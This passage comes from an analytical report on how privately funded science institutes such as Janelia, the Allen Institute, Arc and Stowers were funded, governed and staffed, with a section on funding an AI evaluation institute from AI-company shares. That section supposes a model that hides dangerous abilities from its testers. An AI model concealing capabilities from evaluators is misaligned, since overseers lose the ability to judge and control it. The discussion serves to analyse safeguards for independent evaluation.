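Betzig gives a fuller account in *Eric Betzig*, his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation. In 2005 he and Hess were unemployed. They put in $25,000 each, took some of Hess's old Bell Labs equipment out of storage and built the first PALM microscope in Hess's living room in California. In September they shipped the parts to Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz's laboratory at the National Institutes of Health. She and George Patterson had developed fluorescent molecules that light can switch on. A little light switches on only a few at a time,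 so their images don't overlap and researchers can find the center of each spot. Combining the centers from 10,000 or 20,000 rounds produces an image with a resolution of 20 nanometers.

The first test worked. Betzig had interviewed at Janelia in August 2005 and joined its payroll that October. He and his colleagues submitted the paper in March 2006, and *Science* published it in August, two months before the campus opened.

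HHMI's description is defensible, because it was paying Betzig for most of the time between the first test and the paper. But counting the prize among Janelia's achievements in its first eight years means including a microscope that two unemployed men had paid for themselves. HHMI does deserve credit for hiring Betzig, because it interviewed him before the microscope had worked.

The lattice light-sheet microscope is better evidence of what Janelia can do. It illuminates one very thin layer of a living cell at a time, which does much less damage than lighting the whole cell, so biologists can film the cell for longer. Ernst Stelzer had described light-sheet imaging in a talk at Janelia in 2008. Betzig's postdocs made the sheet thinner, borrowed a technique from their Janelia colleague Mats Gustafsson, and tried the microscope with more than thirty other groups before publishing it in October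 2014. The work took about six years, in a group that averaged three postdocs.

Even this result relied partly on work done elsewhere, since the final design used a theory of light patterns that Betzig had published in 2005. But most of the work happened on the campus. Betzig suspects that this microscope, not PALM, will be "the high water mark of my career".

### The fly connectome

According to Janelia (2021), Rubin began arguing around 2006 for a connectome, or complete wiring map, of the fruit fly's brain, which has more than 100,000 neurons. At the time, the only animal with a complete connectome was a worm with 302 neurons. Rubin estimated that tracing the fly's neurons by hand would take 250 people two decades.

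The FlyEM project team started around 2008 and built on earlier electron-microscope work in the labs of Dmitri Chklovskii and Rick Fetter. At first it mapped small pieces of the fly's visual system by cutting tissue into thin slices and photographing each one. The team identified a circuit that detects motion, which Janelia's *Background* calls a way past a 50-year-old barrier. But the work also showed that the method would not scale up, because the slices were too thick to follow every neuron's finest branches from one slice to the next, and people could not check the computer's tracing fast enough.

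The team switched to a microscope that scans the surface of a block of tissue, shaves off a very thin layer with a beam of ions, and scans again. Engineers had designed these machines to run for minutes or hours, but imaging a fly brain takes months or years without interruption. Betzig's old partner Hess and his colleagues spent nearly a decade making the microscopes reliable. Google supplied software that traces each neuron through the images. Rubin estimated that working with Google made the project more than ten times faster.

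In January 2020 the team released a map of 25,000 neurons, covering about a third of the brain by volume. Janelia's *Unveiling the Biggest and Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain Yet* (2020) reported that the team was on track to finish the whole nervous system by 2022. Although the team had already solved the hardest technical problems, it unveiled the complete map three years late, in October 2025. The paper on the map, which is of a male fly with more than 166,000 neurons, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026.

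Checking probably took most of that time. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, seven microscopes ran for a year to produce the images. Janelia was already collecting them in January 2020 and expected to finish that year, which would leave nearly five years for tracing, correcting and labeling. Januszewski and Jain (2026), who describe Google's part in the project in *A connectomics milestone*, say that verifying and labeling a fly brain's neurons still takes years of human effort.

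The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* put the time needed for the male map at about four years. HHMI's video covers almost 20 years, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026). The four-year figure can only cover work on this one fly, and even then it looks low. The 20-year figure includes learning how to make such a map. A founder would need to allow almost 20 years for a first map and something like four for a second.

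A consortium called FlyWire finished mapping a whole brain before Janelia, publishing a map of a female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons in October 2024. Its core support came from the National Institutes of Health, other government agencies, charities and companies. The consortium had started correcting the computer's tracing only in 2019, but it worked from images that Davi Bock's group had made at Janelia and, according to Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome* (2021), released free to anyone in 2018.

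In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord together, three months before the male map reached a journal. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that the team was partly federally funded. The result of the deletion test is therefore mixed. Scientists with ordinary grants made complete maps at about the same time, but they started after Janelia had spent a decade showing skeptics that it was possible, and the first of those maps depended on Janelia's images. Ordinary grants seem unlikely to have paid for that decade of work.

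### The Allen Institute after its first atlas

The institute took longer to produce its first human brain data than it had taken to complete the mouse atlas. Medical Xpress' *Allen Institute for Brain Science launches Allen Human Brain Atlas* (2010) announced the human data in May 2010, more than three and a half years after the mouse atlas was complete. Jones told Xconomy that the team had to redevelop almost every piece of technology. For example, half a human brain does not fit on a standard microscope slide, so the institute needed six-by-eight-inch slides and a way to scan them.

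The cell atlases came later still. The mouse atlas showed where each gene is active, but sorting neurons into types requires knowing which genes are active together in the same cell. In a trial published in 2016, the institute's scientists measured gene activity in more than 1,600 individual cells from one area of the mouse cortex and found 49 types. In December 2023 they published an atlas of the whole mouse brain, for which they sorted about four million cells into more than 5,300 clusters.

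The seven years from trial to finished atlas are a better measure of the institute's speed than the twenty years between its founding and that atlas. The work could not have begun in 2003, because nobody could then measure the activity of thousands of genes in millions of single cells. The seven-year pace also suggests that a standing organization with trained staff can pick up a new technique when it arrives, which a project that closed in 2006 could not have done.

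### What the comparison leaves out

This comparison suffers from survivorship bias, as the Janelia planners' study of Bell Labs and Cambridge did. All three institutes are still open, and people study them because they did well. Comparisons rarely include institutes that spent ten years and produced nothing, which would lengthen the average considerably. Before the Allen Institute, Paul Allen funded Interval Research, a Palo Alto company that he and the computer scientist David Liddle founded in 1992 to invent new technology. Allen closed it in 2000. It differed from a charity's campus in several ways, but a full comparison of the research Allen funded would have to include it.

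The same bias exists within each institute, because the table lists only projects that worked. Janelia's leaders have closed whole research areas, and nobody has published a list of the projects its labs gave up, with the years spent on each.

Data products also have an advantage over discoveries in a table like this. A team that sets out to map 20,000 genes knows when it has finished and can announce a completion date before it hires anyone. Betzig could not have told HHMI in 2008 about the new kind of microscope he would publish in 2014, because he had not thought of it yet. Institutes that make datasets will therefore seem more punctual than institutes that look for explanations, regardless of how valuable their results are. METR published its time horizon 18 months after its team announced that it would leave the Alignment Research Center. The time horizon is a measurement, so it has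 some of the same advantage.

A dataset or tool may start to matter only years after it is finished. Amy Bernard of the Allen Institute compared the mouse atlas to wildflower seeds scattered in a barren field. Ten years later there are flowers, grass and animals, and nobody can say exactly which of them came from the seeds. In 2019 Rubin and O'Shea thought it would take another decade for the importance of Janelia's tools to become clear, 23 years after the campus opened.

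### What a five-year review could measure

When Janelia opened, Rubin told Weir that it might take five years to know whether a project was going in the right direction and ten "to know if you really accomplished something". If he was right, a five-year review can judge direction but should not count landmark results, because that would reward an institute for hiring people who had just done something famous.

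For a production project, it is useful to measure how fast the rate of work is rising. The Allen Institute's team was due to finish the first 10% of its atlas in late 2004, about 15 months in. At that pace, the whole atlas would have taken twelve and a half years, but the team did the remaining 90% in the next 21 months. "The first 10 percent was the hardest," Jones told Xconomy. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who sat on the scientific advisory board, recalled that the board had doubted the 2006 deadline until Jones took it through the schedule step by step. That review was more useful than a count of finished genes because the board could ask which steps were still slow and why.

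FlyEM would have been harder to judge. Five years in, around 2013, it had mapped a few small pieces of the fly's visual system and found its original method inadequate. But reviewers could have asked how many neurons a person could trace in a year. Rubin's first estimate implies about 20. Janelia's tracing team grew to nearly 50 people over the four years before the 2020 map, so tracing 25,000 neurons took at most 200 person-years, or at least 125 neurons per person each year. This rough figure leaves out the engineers and Google's staff. Still, reviewers can use a number like this to see whether a project is getting closer to its goal years before it has anything to publish.

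To judge an institute's tools and data, reviewers can look for outside scientists who have changed how they work because of them. Ben Barres, a neurobiologist at Stanford, said in 2006 that his whole lab used the mouse atlas "night and day". Reviewers would learn more by phoning twenty such scientists than from download counts.

An honest review would also record when each project began and who was funding it then, which would have distinguished PALM from the lattice light-sheet microscope. It would include projects that stopped and compare promised completion dates with actual ones. Finishing in 2025 instead of 2022 was not a reason to close FlyEM, but a donor who had seen several such delays would know to plan for more years of funding than the next team asks for.

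## Donors, boards and whether institutes outlive their founders

Janelia's fly team worked for almost 20 years before it finished its map, and HHMI could keep paying because it already had the money. An institute that lives on a pledge needs a donor who remains able and willing to pay for as long as its slowest project runs, or a successor who will take over the payments. It also matters who can change the funding decision later. The table compares the institutes on both points and adds the Stowers Institute, a biology institute in Kansas City with an unusual source of income.

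| Institute | Source of money | Kind of money | Who can change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia | HHMI, which had $24.2 billion in 2023 | Endowment, held by the parent charity | HHMI's trustees and managers |
| Allen Institute | Paul Allen, then mainly a $3.1 billion fund from his estate; also government grants | Pledges and continuing support, not its own endowment | Its board and the fund, both chaired by Jody Allen |
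| Ai2 | Mainly the same fund; also project sponsors | Annual support and fixed awards | Its board, and the fund |
| Arc Institute | Technology donors, who promised more than $650 million | Pledge | Its founders, one of whom is a major donor |
| Stowers Institute | An investment firm, which has provided more than $2 billion since 2000 | 40% of the firm's dividends each year | The institute, though the firm's profits set its income |

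### How HHMI survived Howard Hughes

HHMI looks stable today, but for eight years after its founder died, nobody had clear authority to run it. Howard Hughes, the aviation and film tycoon, set it up in 1953 and was its only trustee when he died in 1976. Its main asset was a single company, the defense manufacturer Hughes Aircraft. According to HHMI, the Delaware Court of Chancery appointed eight trustees for life in 1984. The next year they sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors for about $5 billion in cash and shares, which let HHMI spread its money over many investments.

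The new trustees soon reached a settlement with the tax authorities. According to The Scientist's *HHMI to Boost, Broaden Spending on Research*, HHMI agreed to spend another $50 million a year on top of the $200 million it already spent on medical research. The chairman of the trustees, George Thorn, welcomed the deal because it also let HHMI fund things it previously could not, such as education grants. But the settlement points to a weakness of endowments, since trustees who want the money to last forever have a reason to spend it slowly.

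HHMI's trustees now serve five-year terms and choose their own successors with the help of a nominating committee. No donor or government has to approve their choices. Hanna Gray, a former president of the University of Chicago, was the last of the eight court-appointed trustees to retire. She chaired the board from 1997 to 2010, while HHMI planned and opened Janelia. Kurt Schmoke, a former mayor of Baltimore, chaired it for the next decade, and in 2020 the trustees elected Clayton Rose, then president of Bowdoin College (Bowdoin News, *President Clayton Rose Elected Chair of Trustees for Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, 2020). One recent addition is Edith Heard, who was running the European Molecular Biology Laboratory when HHMI announced her election.

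HHMI's assets have also grown, from $16 billion when Janelia opened to $24.2 billion in diversified net assets at the end of its 2023 financial year.

Impala's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, a copy of the text in HHMI's tax filing, lists Janelia as one of three research programs, with 25 group leaders, 18 senior group leaders and nine Janelia scholars in the 2024 financial year. If HHMI spent 4% of its endowment a year, or about $970 million, Janelia's $130 million operating budget would take about 13% of that. HHMI could therefore close Janelia and remain one of the largest medical charities in the country. The endowment keeps HHMI from running out of money, but Janelia's scientists are still exposed to changes of plan, such as the one that affected the heads of its rodent labs in 2026.

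### One sister, three boards

Paul Allen paid for his institute in installments. After the first $100 million, he promised another $300 million for brain science in 2012 and $100 million for cell science in 2014. He died in October 2018, and the immunology institute opened two months later with $125 million he had committed. These sums paid for particular programs, so after his death the institute could have closed as the money ran out.

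The Allen Institute continued after Paul Allen's death, mainly because his sister Jody carried on. She chaired the board when the institute named Rui Costa its new chief executive, and the announcement describes her as a co-founder (Allen Institute, 2021). The outgoing chief executive, Allan Jones, joined the board. Within about three years the institute had lost its founder and the chief executive who had built it, but it went on to open a new division and start its largest program in years.

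She chairs the Fund for Science and Technology, sits on Ai2's board and is president of a separate family foundation. The fund dates from 2022 but worked quietly until August 2025, when it announced at least $500 million in grants over four years (Halverson, *Paul Allen estate-backed fund launches with $500M in science grants*). The first grants went to four other Seattle organizations, including a cancer center and a children's hospital. The fund's chief executive, Lynda Stuart, said it would pay for early, risky ideas that other funders avoid, and that it was planning up to ten years ahead.

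Those grants come to $125 million a year, about 4% of the fund's $3.1 billion, which is roughly what an endowment can pay out without shrinking. Ai2 alone spent more than $125 million in 2024. It is unclear whether the $500 million includes support for Ai2 and the Allen Institute. If it does not, the fund will have to spend down its capital, receive more from the estate, or give less to one of the two institutes. The reported change in how it supports Ai2 would fit a reduction in giving.

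Having one person on all three boards has helped, because she knows what her brother wanted and can move quickly. But if she changed her mind, no other large donor could challenge her. Allen's institutes have also not yet had to manage without a member of his family, a transition HHMI made decades ago.

### Arc's pledge

Arc Institute announced at its launch in 2021 that its donors "will contribute" more than $650 million, so the figure was a pledge. According to Big Think, the donors include Patrick Collison, his brother John, with whom he co-founded Stripe, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Each fortune comes largely from one asset. Stripe was a private company, whose shares are hard to sell quickly, and cryptocurrencies can lose most of their value in a year.

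Arc has more than 400 staff. At the Allen Institute's 2016 cost of $240,000 per person, they would cost about $96 million a year, and the $650 million pledged to Arc would last less than seven years. If Arc invested the pledge and spent only a 4% annual return, it could pay for about 108 people. Supporting its present staff indefinitely would take an endowment of roughly $2.4 billion. Arc will therefore probably have to ask for more money at about the time its first eight-year appointments come up for renewal.

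Arc's governance is close to its donors. Konermann, who runs the institute, is married to Patrick Collison, a founder and major donor. The launch announcement named the founders but no board, and gave no rule for replacing the founders. Having donors this close helps a young institute, because they understand the science and need no persuading. But if directors wanted to replace a founder, doing so might put a large part of the budget at risk.

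### A share of the dividends

Jim Stowers, who founded the investment firm American Century, and his wife Virginia set up the Stowers Institute in 1994. The institute receives 40% of the firm's dividends every year, which has brought it more than $2 billion since 2000 (Stowers Institute, 2026), or roughly $75 million a year. The institute supports 20 independent research programs and about 500 people. The payments continued after Jim Stowers died in 2014.

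The arrangement lies between an endowment and a pledge. No donor has to decide each year whether to give, but all the income comes from one investment firm, which earns less when markets fall. Dividends usually move less than share prices because companies dislike cutting them, so the institute's income is steadier than if it sold shares every year. Conflicts of interest are not a serious concern, because the institute's scientists study cells and their discoveries are unlikely to affect mutual fund sales.

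### Two institutes that did not last

Paul Allen kept funding the Allen Institute, but he closed Interval Research in 2000, eight years into a ten-year plan to spend about $100 million on it. Its researchers had invented a lot but sold little, and Allen's attention had moved to cable television, in which he had invested billions of dollars. Interval's last projects had also shifted to cable. Allen was one of the richest people in the world and could easily have paid for the remaining two years, but he controlled the company, and no independent board could require him to continue.

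Gerald Edelman, who had shared a Nobel Prize for working out the structure of antibodies, founded the Neurosciences Institute in New York in 1981 to give a few scientists freedom to study how the brain works. It moved to California in the 1990s and built an admired campus in La Jolla, near San Diego. It ran short of money, gave up the campus in 2012 and moved somewhere much smaller. Edelman died in 2014.

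The institute had grants and donations but evidently no endowment large enough to carry it through a bad period. Its reputation depended heavily on Edelman, who was over 80 when it shrank, and donors to a famous scientist may not want to fund his successor. The two cases suggest that a founder's money and fame are poor substitutes for capital that the institute owns. HHMI had that capital but lacked a board, which a court could appoint.

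### Fortunes made of AI shares

A new AI institute could now look for donors much richer than Paul Allen was. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pots of charitable money, all held in shares.

Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a baseline, reportedly $83 a share, so the first increase could come at $124.50. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and Anthropic matches each share given with up to three more. The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion altogether at $83.

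Little of this has reached any charity. Most employees must wait up to 180 days before they can sell or give away the bulk of their shares, and the founders must wait up to a year for theirs. In its filing with regulators, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will get the money.

The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it does not have to pay out a minimum each year or publish its tax returns, as a private foundation would. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told The New Indian Express (*From Carnegie to Claude*) that decisions therefore stay with Anthropic and "transparency is voluntary." Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities. The fund may be unlikely to support an outside interpretability institute. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains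 that the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work also has commercial value. The fund is meant for other purposes, such as large gifts to traditional charities or payments to people affected by AI. Anthropic's founders and employees are more plausible donors.

The OpenAI Foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held, though it was new in its present form and has since hired more staff. Its AI Resilience program supports technical work on the risks of AI, so it could in principle fund an evaluator. However, the foundation also controls OpenAI (EconoTimes,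 *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), so an evaluator that took its money would be funded by the organization that controls one of the companies it tested.

AI donors may give less than news coverage suggests. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." He still expects AI donors to give faster than earlier ones, because they think the technology is both very dangerous and very promising.

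### What a falling share price does to a budget

Suppose one of these donors promises an institute ten million Anthropic shares, one million a year for ten years, and the institute sells each batch as it arrives. Its income each year is one million times that year's share price, and dividing that by the cost per person gives the number of people it can employ. Ai2 spent somewhere between $370,000 and $450,000 per person, so this example uses $400,000.

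In Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market, its shares fell to $73.85 on November 25 and reached a record $122.18 on December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

| Share price | Income from one million shares | People employed | Value of the whole pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $122.18 (record) | $122 million | 305 | $1.22 billion |
| $83 (sale price) | $83 million | 207 | $830 million |
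| $73.85 (low) | $74 million | 185 | $739 million |
| $41.50 (half the sale price) | $41.5 million | 104 | $415 million |

The institute's work is the same in every row. If its director had hired 305 people at the December price and the shares fell back to $83, the institute would have to lay off nearly a third of them, even though the shares would still be worth what the first public investors paid.

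A promise in dollars is safer for the institute than a promise in shares. If the donor owes $83 million a year and the share price halves, the donor has to sell two million shares a year instead of one million. A founder of Anthropic, with more than 240 million shares, could do that easily. A less wealthy employee might not be able to, and anyone whose pledge is revocable might choose not to.

The institute could also ask for all ten million shares at the start and sell them at $83, raising $830 million. It could spend that over ten years at the same rate as before and keep any investment returns. If it wanted to last forever, a 4% payout would give it $33 million a year, enough for 83 people. This choice matters more for AI than for fly-brain research, because someone who thinks the next ten years will be the dangerous ones has good reason to prefer 207 people now to 83 in perpetuity.

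### Testing the company that made the donor rich

Suppose the institute still holds the ten million shares, and its staff discover that Anthropic's newest model can hide dangerous abilities from its testers. If they publish and the share price falls by 10% from $83, the institute loses $83 million, a year's budget. Everyone who works there can calculate that loss, so it could discourage them from publishing even if nobody complains to the director.

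Holding shares in one company also distorts the comparison with its rivals. A harsh report on OpenAI might send customers to Anthropic and raise the value of the institute's shares in it. Even if the staff ignored this, OpenAI could reasonably object to giving unreleased models to an organization that would profit from bad news about them.

Falsification is less likely than small, defensible choices. The staff might test a rival's model first, ask for one more experiment before publishing, or call a finding preliminary when they would have called it worrying in somebody else's model. Outsiders can't easily detect these choices because each one has a respectable scientific reason.

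An evaluator might also be legally unable to sell the shares when it needed cash. American securities law generally bars people from trading on important information they received in confidence, and an evaluator with early access to a company's models would often have such information.

Chris Olah is the hardest case among possible donors to an interpretability institute. He co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research, and his fortune was about $20 billion at the $83 price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). He has pledged 80% of his shares, and few rich people understand the subject as well, so he would be an obvious person to ask for money and could also give good advice. But an institute he funded would at some point have to judge whether his own team's methods worked.

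A founder who gives away shares still has some interest in the company. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that Anthropic's founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A founder who gave away 98% of their shares would still help cast those votes. A separate trust limits this power by appointing a majority of the board.

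The case for taking the money anyway is that without it there may be no institute, or only one too small to keep up. The companies test their own models, and their employees have far more at stake than an outside charity would. Some of the donors also made their fortunes at a company they founded because they were worried about AI, and they may want a critical evaluator more than most people do. These are fair points, and they are stronger for interpretability research on open models, where anyone can repeat the experiment, than for a verdict on a model that nobody else has seen. METR, which refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, has shown that a few dozen evaluators can operate without this money, but nobody has tried it with several hundred.

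### Safeguards and what they cost

A donor can hand over the money before the institute has tested anything. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to KSL. But as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on their price. The couple's grantmaking organization, Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, some of it to AI safety.

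Donors give up control when they transfer money early, so they often prefer to pay year by year. Anthropic's founders also can't hand over most of their shares yet. But they sold more than 23 million shares at the listing, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale raised about $1.9 billion before tax, and the cash could pay for a 200-person institute for more than 20 years.

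Selling the shares and diversifying deals with both the budget and the conflict. HHMI's trustees did something similar with Hughes Aircraft. However, the institute gives up later gains if the company keeps growing. An institute that sold ten million shares at $83 in November would have missed $392 million in gains by December 3. Its directors would need to explain that calmly to the donor, whose temperament and experience probably favor holding on to shares.

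Having several funders gives an institute some protection if one loses interest or runs out of money. Effective altruists, who try to give where the money will do most good, lost one of their largest donors in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He later went to prison for fraud. METR's former parent, the Alignment Research Center, decided to return a $1.25 million grant from his foundation.

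Yet five donors with AI shares are exposed to the same risk. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing. In the same period OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion and put off its own listing, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The shares do not always move together. On November 23, for example, the Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic fell. But a broad loss of confidence in AI would hit all these donors at once, so an institute also needs some money from foundations, governments or people whose wealth comes from elsewhere. Staff would then have to spend time raising money and reporting to people who want different things, which is much of what Janelia and Arc were built to avoid.

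Independent directors cost less than any other safeguard and are the easiest to get wrong. A board can forbid donors to see results before publication, decide when to sell shares, and dismiss an institute director who delays an awkward report, but only if the donor cannot dismiss the board. The donor could choose the first members and then let them elect their successors for fixed terms, as HHMI's trustees do. Many people who understand AI evaluation well enough to serve have worked for AI companies and own shares in them, so the board would need some members from medicine, auditing or law, who would take longer to learn the subject. Such a board could also end a program that the founder or the scientists still believed in, as HHMI did at Janelia.

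## Training and university affiliation

A private institute can hire people of any age, but it usually can't award a PhD. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory is one of the few that can. The others need a university's help if they want students. Students are useful because they do experiments for a modest stipend, and because a lab that has watched someone work for five years knows far more about them than it could learn from an interview. An institute that trains nobody has to compete with other employers for people trained elsewhere.

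### Janelia's few students

Janelia's founders deliberately kept their distance from universities, but they always meant to take some students. When the campus opened, The Scientist reported that graduate students would come through partnerships with the University of Chicago and the University of Cambridge, and that the campus would have lab space for a rotation of 100 visiting scientists. By 2019, according to Rubin and O'Shea, 23 students had earned PhDs from Cambridge, Chicago or Johns Hopkins for research done at Janelia, fewer than two a year. Another 12 graduate and medical students had visited for a year or more.

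Janelia's *Joint Graduate Programs* currently lists two programs, both with Johns Hopkins, one in neuroscience and the other across biology and engineering. According to Janelia's *Joint Graduate Program in Neuroscience*, students in the first program spend a year at Hopkins in Baltimore, then live at Janelia while they do their thesis research. Each has a research mentor at Janelia and a second mentor at Hopkins, who typically chairs the thesis committee. Hopkins therefore keeps control of its degree, and a Janelia group leader can't pass or fail a student alone.

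Hopkins students get places in well-equipped labs, and Janelia pays most of the cost. According to Janelia, students in the 2023–24 academic year received a Hopkins-level stipend in their first year and a Janelia stipend after that. Both institutions take few students. According to Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Neuroscience Training Program (NTP)*, Hopkins admitted six neuroscience students from 724 applicants in 2026. Most of them will never work at Janelia.

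### Arc and its three universities

Arc set up in the Stanford Research Park. Stanford University's *Stanford collaboration with Arc Institute aims to expand academic, research and funding* (2021) describes the terms of the collaboration. Departments at Stanford, Berkeley and UCSF can appoint Arc's investigators to their faculties, and PhD students at the three universities can do their research in Arc's labs.

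The universities get professors whose research someone else funds, and money for professors who do not move to the institute. In its 2025 round, Arc Institute gave seven professors at the partner universities $1 million each over five years and another 15 a single gift of $100,000 each. This comes to $8.5 million, about $5 million of it for Stanford faculty. UCSF (2021) quotes its chancellor, Sam Hawgood, as hoping that the partnership would also move ideas "into new companies and the clinic."

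In return, the universities lose some laboratories. *From AI to Cancer, Arc Institute Supports Curiosity-Driven Science at UCSF* (Gadye, 2023) reported that Hani Goodarzi would move his lab to Arc and keep his UCSF post. It also named Isha Jain among three professors who would get $1 million and keep their labs at UCSF. Arc now lists her as a Core Investigator, and all Core Investigators have their labs in Palo Alto. A five-year grant is a sensible way for Arc to get to know a scientist before offering eight years of full funding, but UCSF probably sees it partly as a way to recruit its professors.

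UCSF's professors have only a limited say in such arrangements. According to UCSF Academic Senate (2023), the chancellor must show the faculty's representatives any new agreement with a private research institute that affects the status of faculty or students. They have ten business days to comment in confidence, and the chancellor can then sign the agreement even if they object. UCSF adopted this rule in May 2023, 17 months after it announced its partnership with Arc.

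### Who hires and who grants tenure

The terms of affiliation depend on the university. Arc and Stanford's bioengineering department have been looking for a senior scientist to hold posts at both. According to Stanford's advertisement, which Association Trends reposted in November 2025, each runs its own search and both committees must choose the same person. Stanford grants tenure, and Arc provides the laboratory and annual research budget. The person hired must also teach undergraduate and graduate courses, although institutes like Arc were supposed to free scientists from such work.

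Arc Institute ran the search for a neurology post, and UCSF would then invite the person Arc selected to apply for a faculty position in its "In Residence" series. Positions in that series generally carry no tenure and rely on money from outside the state budget. An investigator whom Arc dropped after eight years would have much more job security in the Stanford post than in the UCSF one.

A university department that votes on an institute's hires can block them. Rubin's microscope builder could not get a job in a physics department, and a committee of physicists voting on the institute's hires would have turned him down too. Janelia could hire him because it made the decision alone. Rubin and O'Shea write that Janelia has hired "brilliant misfits" who flourished there but would probably not have thrived as university faculty.

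Arc can avoid the veto, since Arc Institute's *Arc Core Investigators* states only that investigators "may have" a university appointment. Maya Arce, who opened her lab at Arc in September 2025 as a Science Fellow, is affiliated with Arc alone. Gadye reported that Arc might have as many as 15 Core Investigators by 2025, but it had nine that fall. Requiring two committees to agree may have slowed hiring, though the shortfall may have other causes.

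### Who owns the inventions

Ownership of inventions is fairly simple at Janelia because HHMI employs the scientists and there is no host university to share rights with. HHMI's *IP Protection and Licensing at Host Institutions* requires HHMI investigators at universities to assign their rights in inventions to HHMI. That policy covers how rights are divided with host institutions, so it excludes Janelia.

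Ownership of inventions is harder to settle at Arc. Under the University of California's *UC Policy on Inventions, Patents, and Innovation Transfer*, the university does not own an invention if the inventor used no university money, used no university facilities, and did not make it as part of their job. A Berkeley professor working in Arc's building on Arc's budget can easily meet the first two conditions, but the third is hard to establish because she has two jobs. If her student runs one sample on a microscope at Berkeley, the second becomes hard to establish as well.

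Stanford University's *Research Policy Handbook* generally requires people who take part in research projects there to assign an invention to the university if they made it during that work or used more than incidental university resources. Stanford then shares the royalties with them. Arc's staff work with the three universities' patent lawyers on joint filings and licenses, so at least some inventions evidently have two owners.

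An AI evaluation institute would make few things worth patenting, but it might want to give away some of its software and test sets and keep others secret. Sharing ownership with a university makes both harder, because the university may disagree. It would be worth agreeing in advance that the institute alone decides what to release.

### When a lab closes

A PhD is long compared with most appointments at these institutes. Neuroscience students at Hopkins take 5.9 years on average. If the joint students are typical, they spend nearly five of those years at Janelia, about as long as a new group leader's first term. A student who joins a lab in its second year will still be there when reviewers decide whether the lab continues.

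A Johns Hopkins PhD student who had just joined a Janelia rodent lab when Janelia gave those labs three years to wind down would be about two years short of the time a typical thesis takes. She could try to finish faster, move to another lab on campus, or return to Hopkins and start again with someone else. The last option exists only because she is a Hopkins student. The medical school guarantees its PhD students financial support, subject to its contract with their union, and her Hopkins mentor's job doesn't depend on Janelia's research plans.

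Students at Arc have similar protection from their own universities. If Arc doesn't renew an investigator who has a faculty post, the investigator could in principle move the lab back to campus, students included, though the lab would need new funding. A Science Fellow without a university post would have no campus to move a lab to.

Postdocs are at greater risk than PhD students when a group leader leaves, because no university has committed to supporting them until they finish. In 2019, Janelia's labs had five times as many postdocs as PhD students. HHMI gives its exit funding to the group leader, who decides how much of it to spend on postdocs.

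### The Allen Institute's fellowships

The Allen Institute needs students less because salaried teams do its experiments. It offers two temporary fellowships. The *Shanahan Foundation Fellowship* supports early-career scientists working between data science and neuroscience, and the *Studio D3 Fellowship* is for people who want to apply mathematics and computing to biology. Another program, for "next generation leaders", aims to foster promising bioscientists.

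This avoids most of the difficulties above. No professors need tenure, no second institution owns the data, and the fellowships don't leave anyone with an unfinished thesis. When a project ends, the institute can move its team members to another. Universities gain jobs for their graduates and free data for their laboratories, but no research places for their students.

The drawback is that the institute depends on others for nearly all its recruits' early training. That has worked in biology, which has a surplus of PhDs. AI safety has no such surplus, and AI companies hire many of the best people before they finish a degree.

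### Where Janelia's people went

Janelia has reported that 41% of its postdocs went on to faculty or group leader positions. The figure comes from an undated flyer, apparently from around 2019, that includes no comparison group and no outcomes for the other 59%. The figure is encouraging given that Janelia tells people not to worry about publishing, but it chooses its postdocs from a strong applicant pool, and many of them might have done as well elsewhere.

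One Janelia lab's *Alumni* page lists three former members who became assistant professors, at the University of Alberta, Johns Hopkins and the Cleveland Clinic's research institute, and a fourth who is an associate director at a biotechnology company in Shanghai. Such pages are more likely to include people who got good jobs.

Some group leaders won transfers that let them stay on HHMI's payroll. Janelia (2022) announced that Gwyneth Card and Tzumin Lee had become HHMI investigators. Card, who had led a lab at Janelia for 12 years, moved to Columbia University. Karel Svoboda, one of Janelia's first group leaders, left to run the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, which is also privately funded. Sean Eddy moved to Harvard and lost his NIH funding there, which shows how quickly someone who leaves internal funding can face the problems it was meant to solve.

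These are successful people, and nobody has published a full list, so a scientist considering a job at Janelia can't work out the odds of similar success.

### Short programs in AI safety

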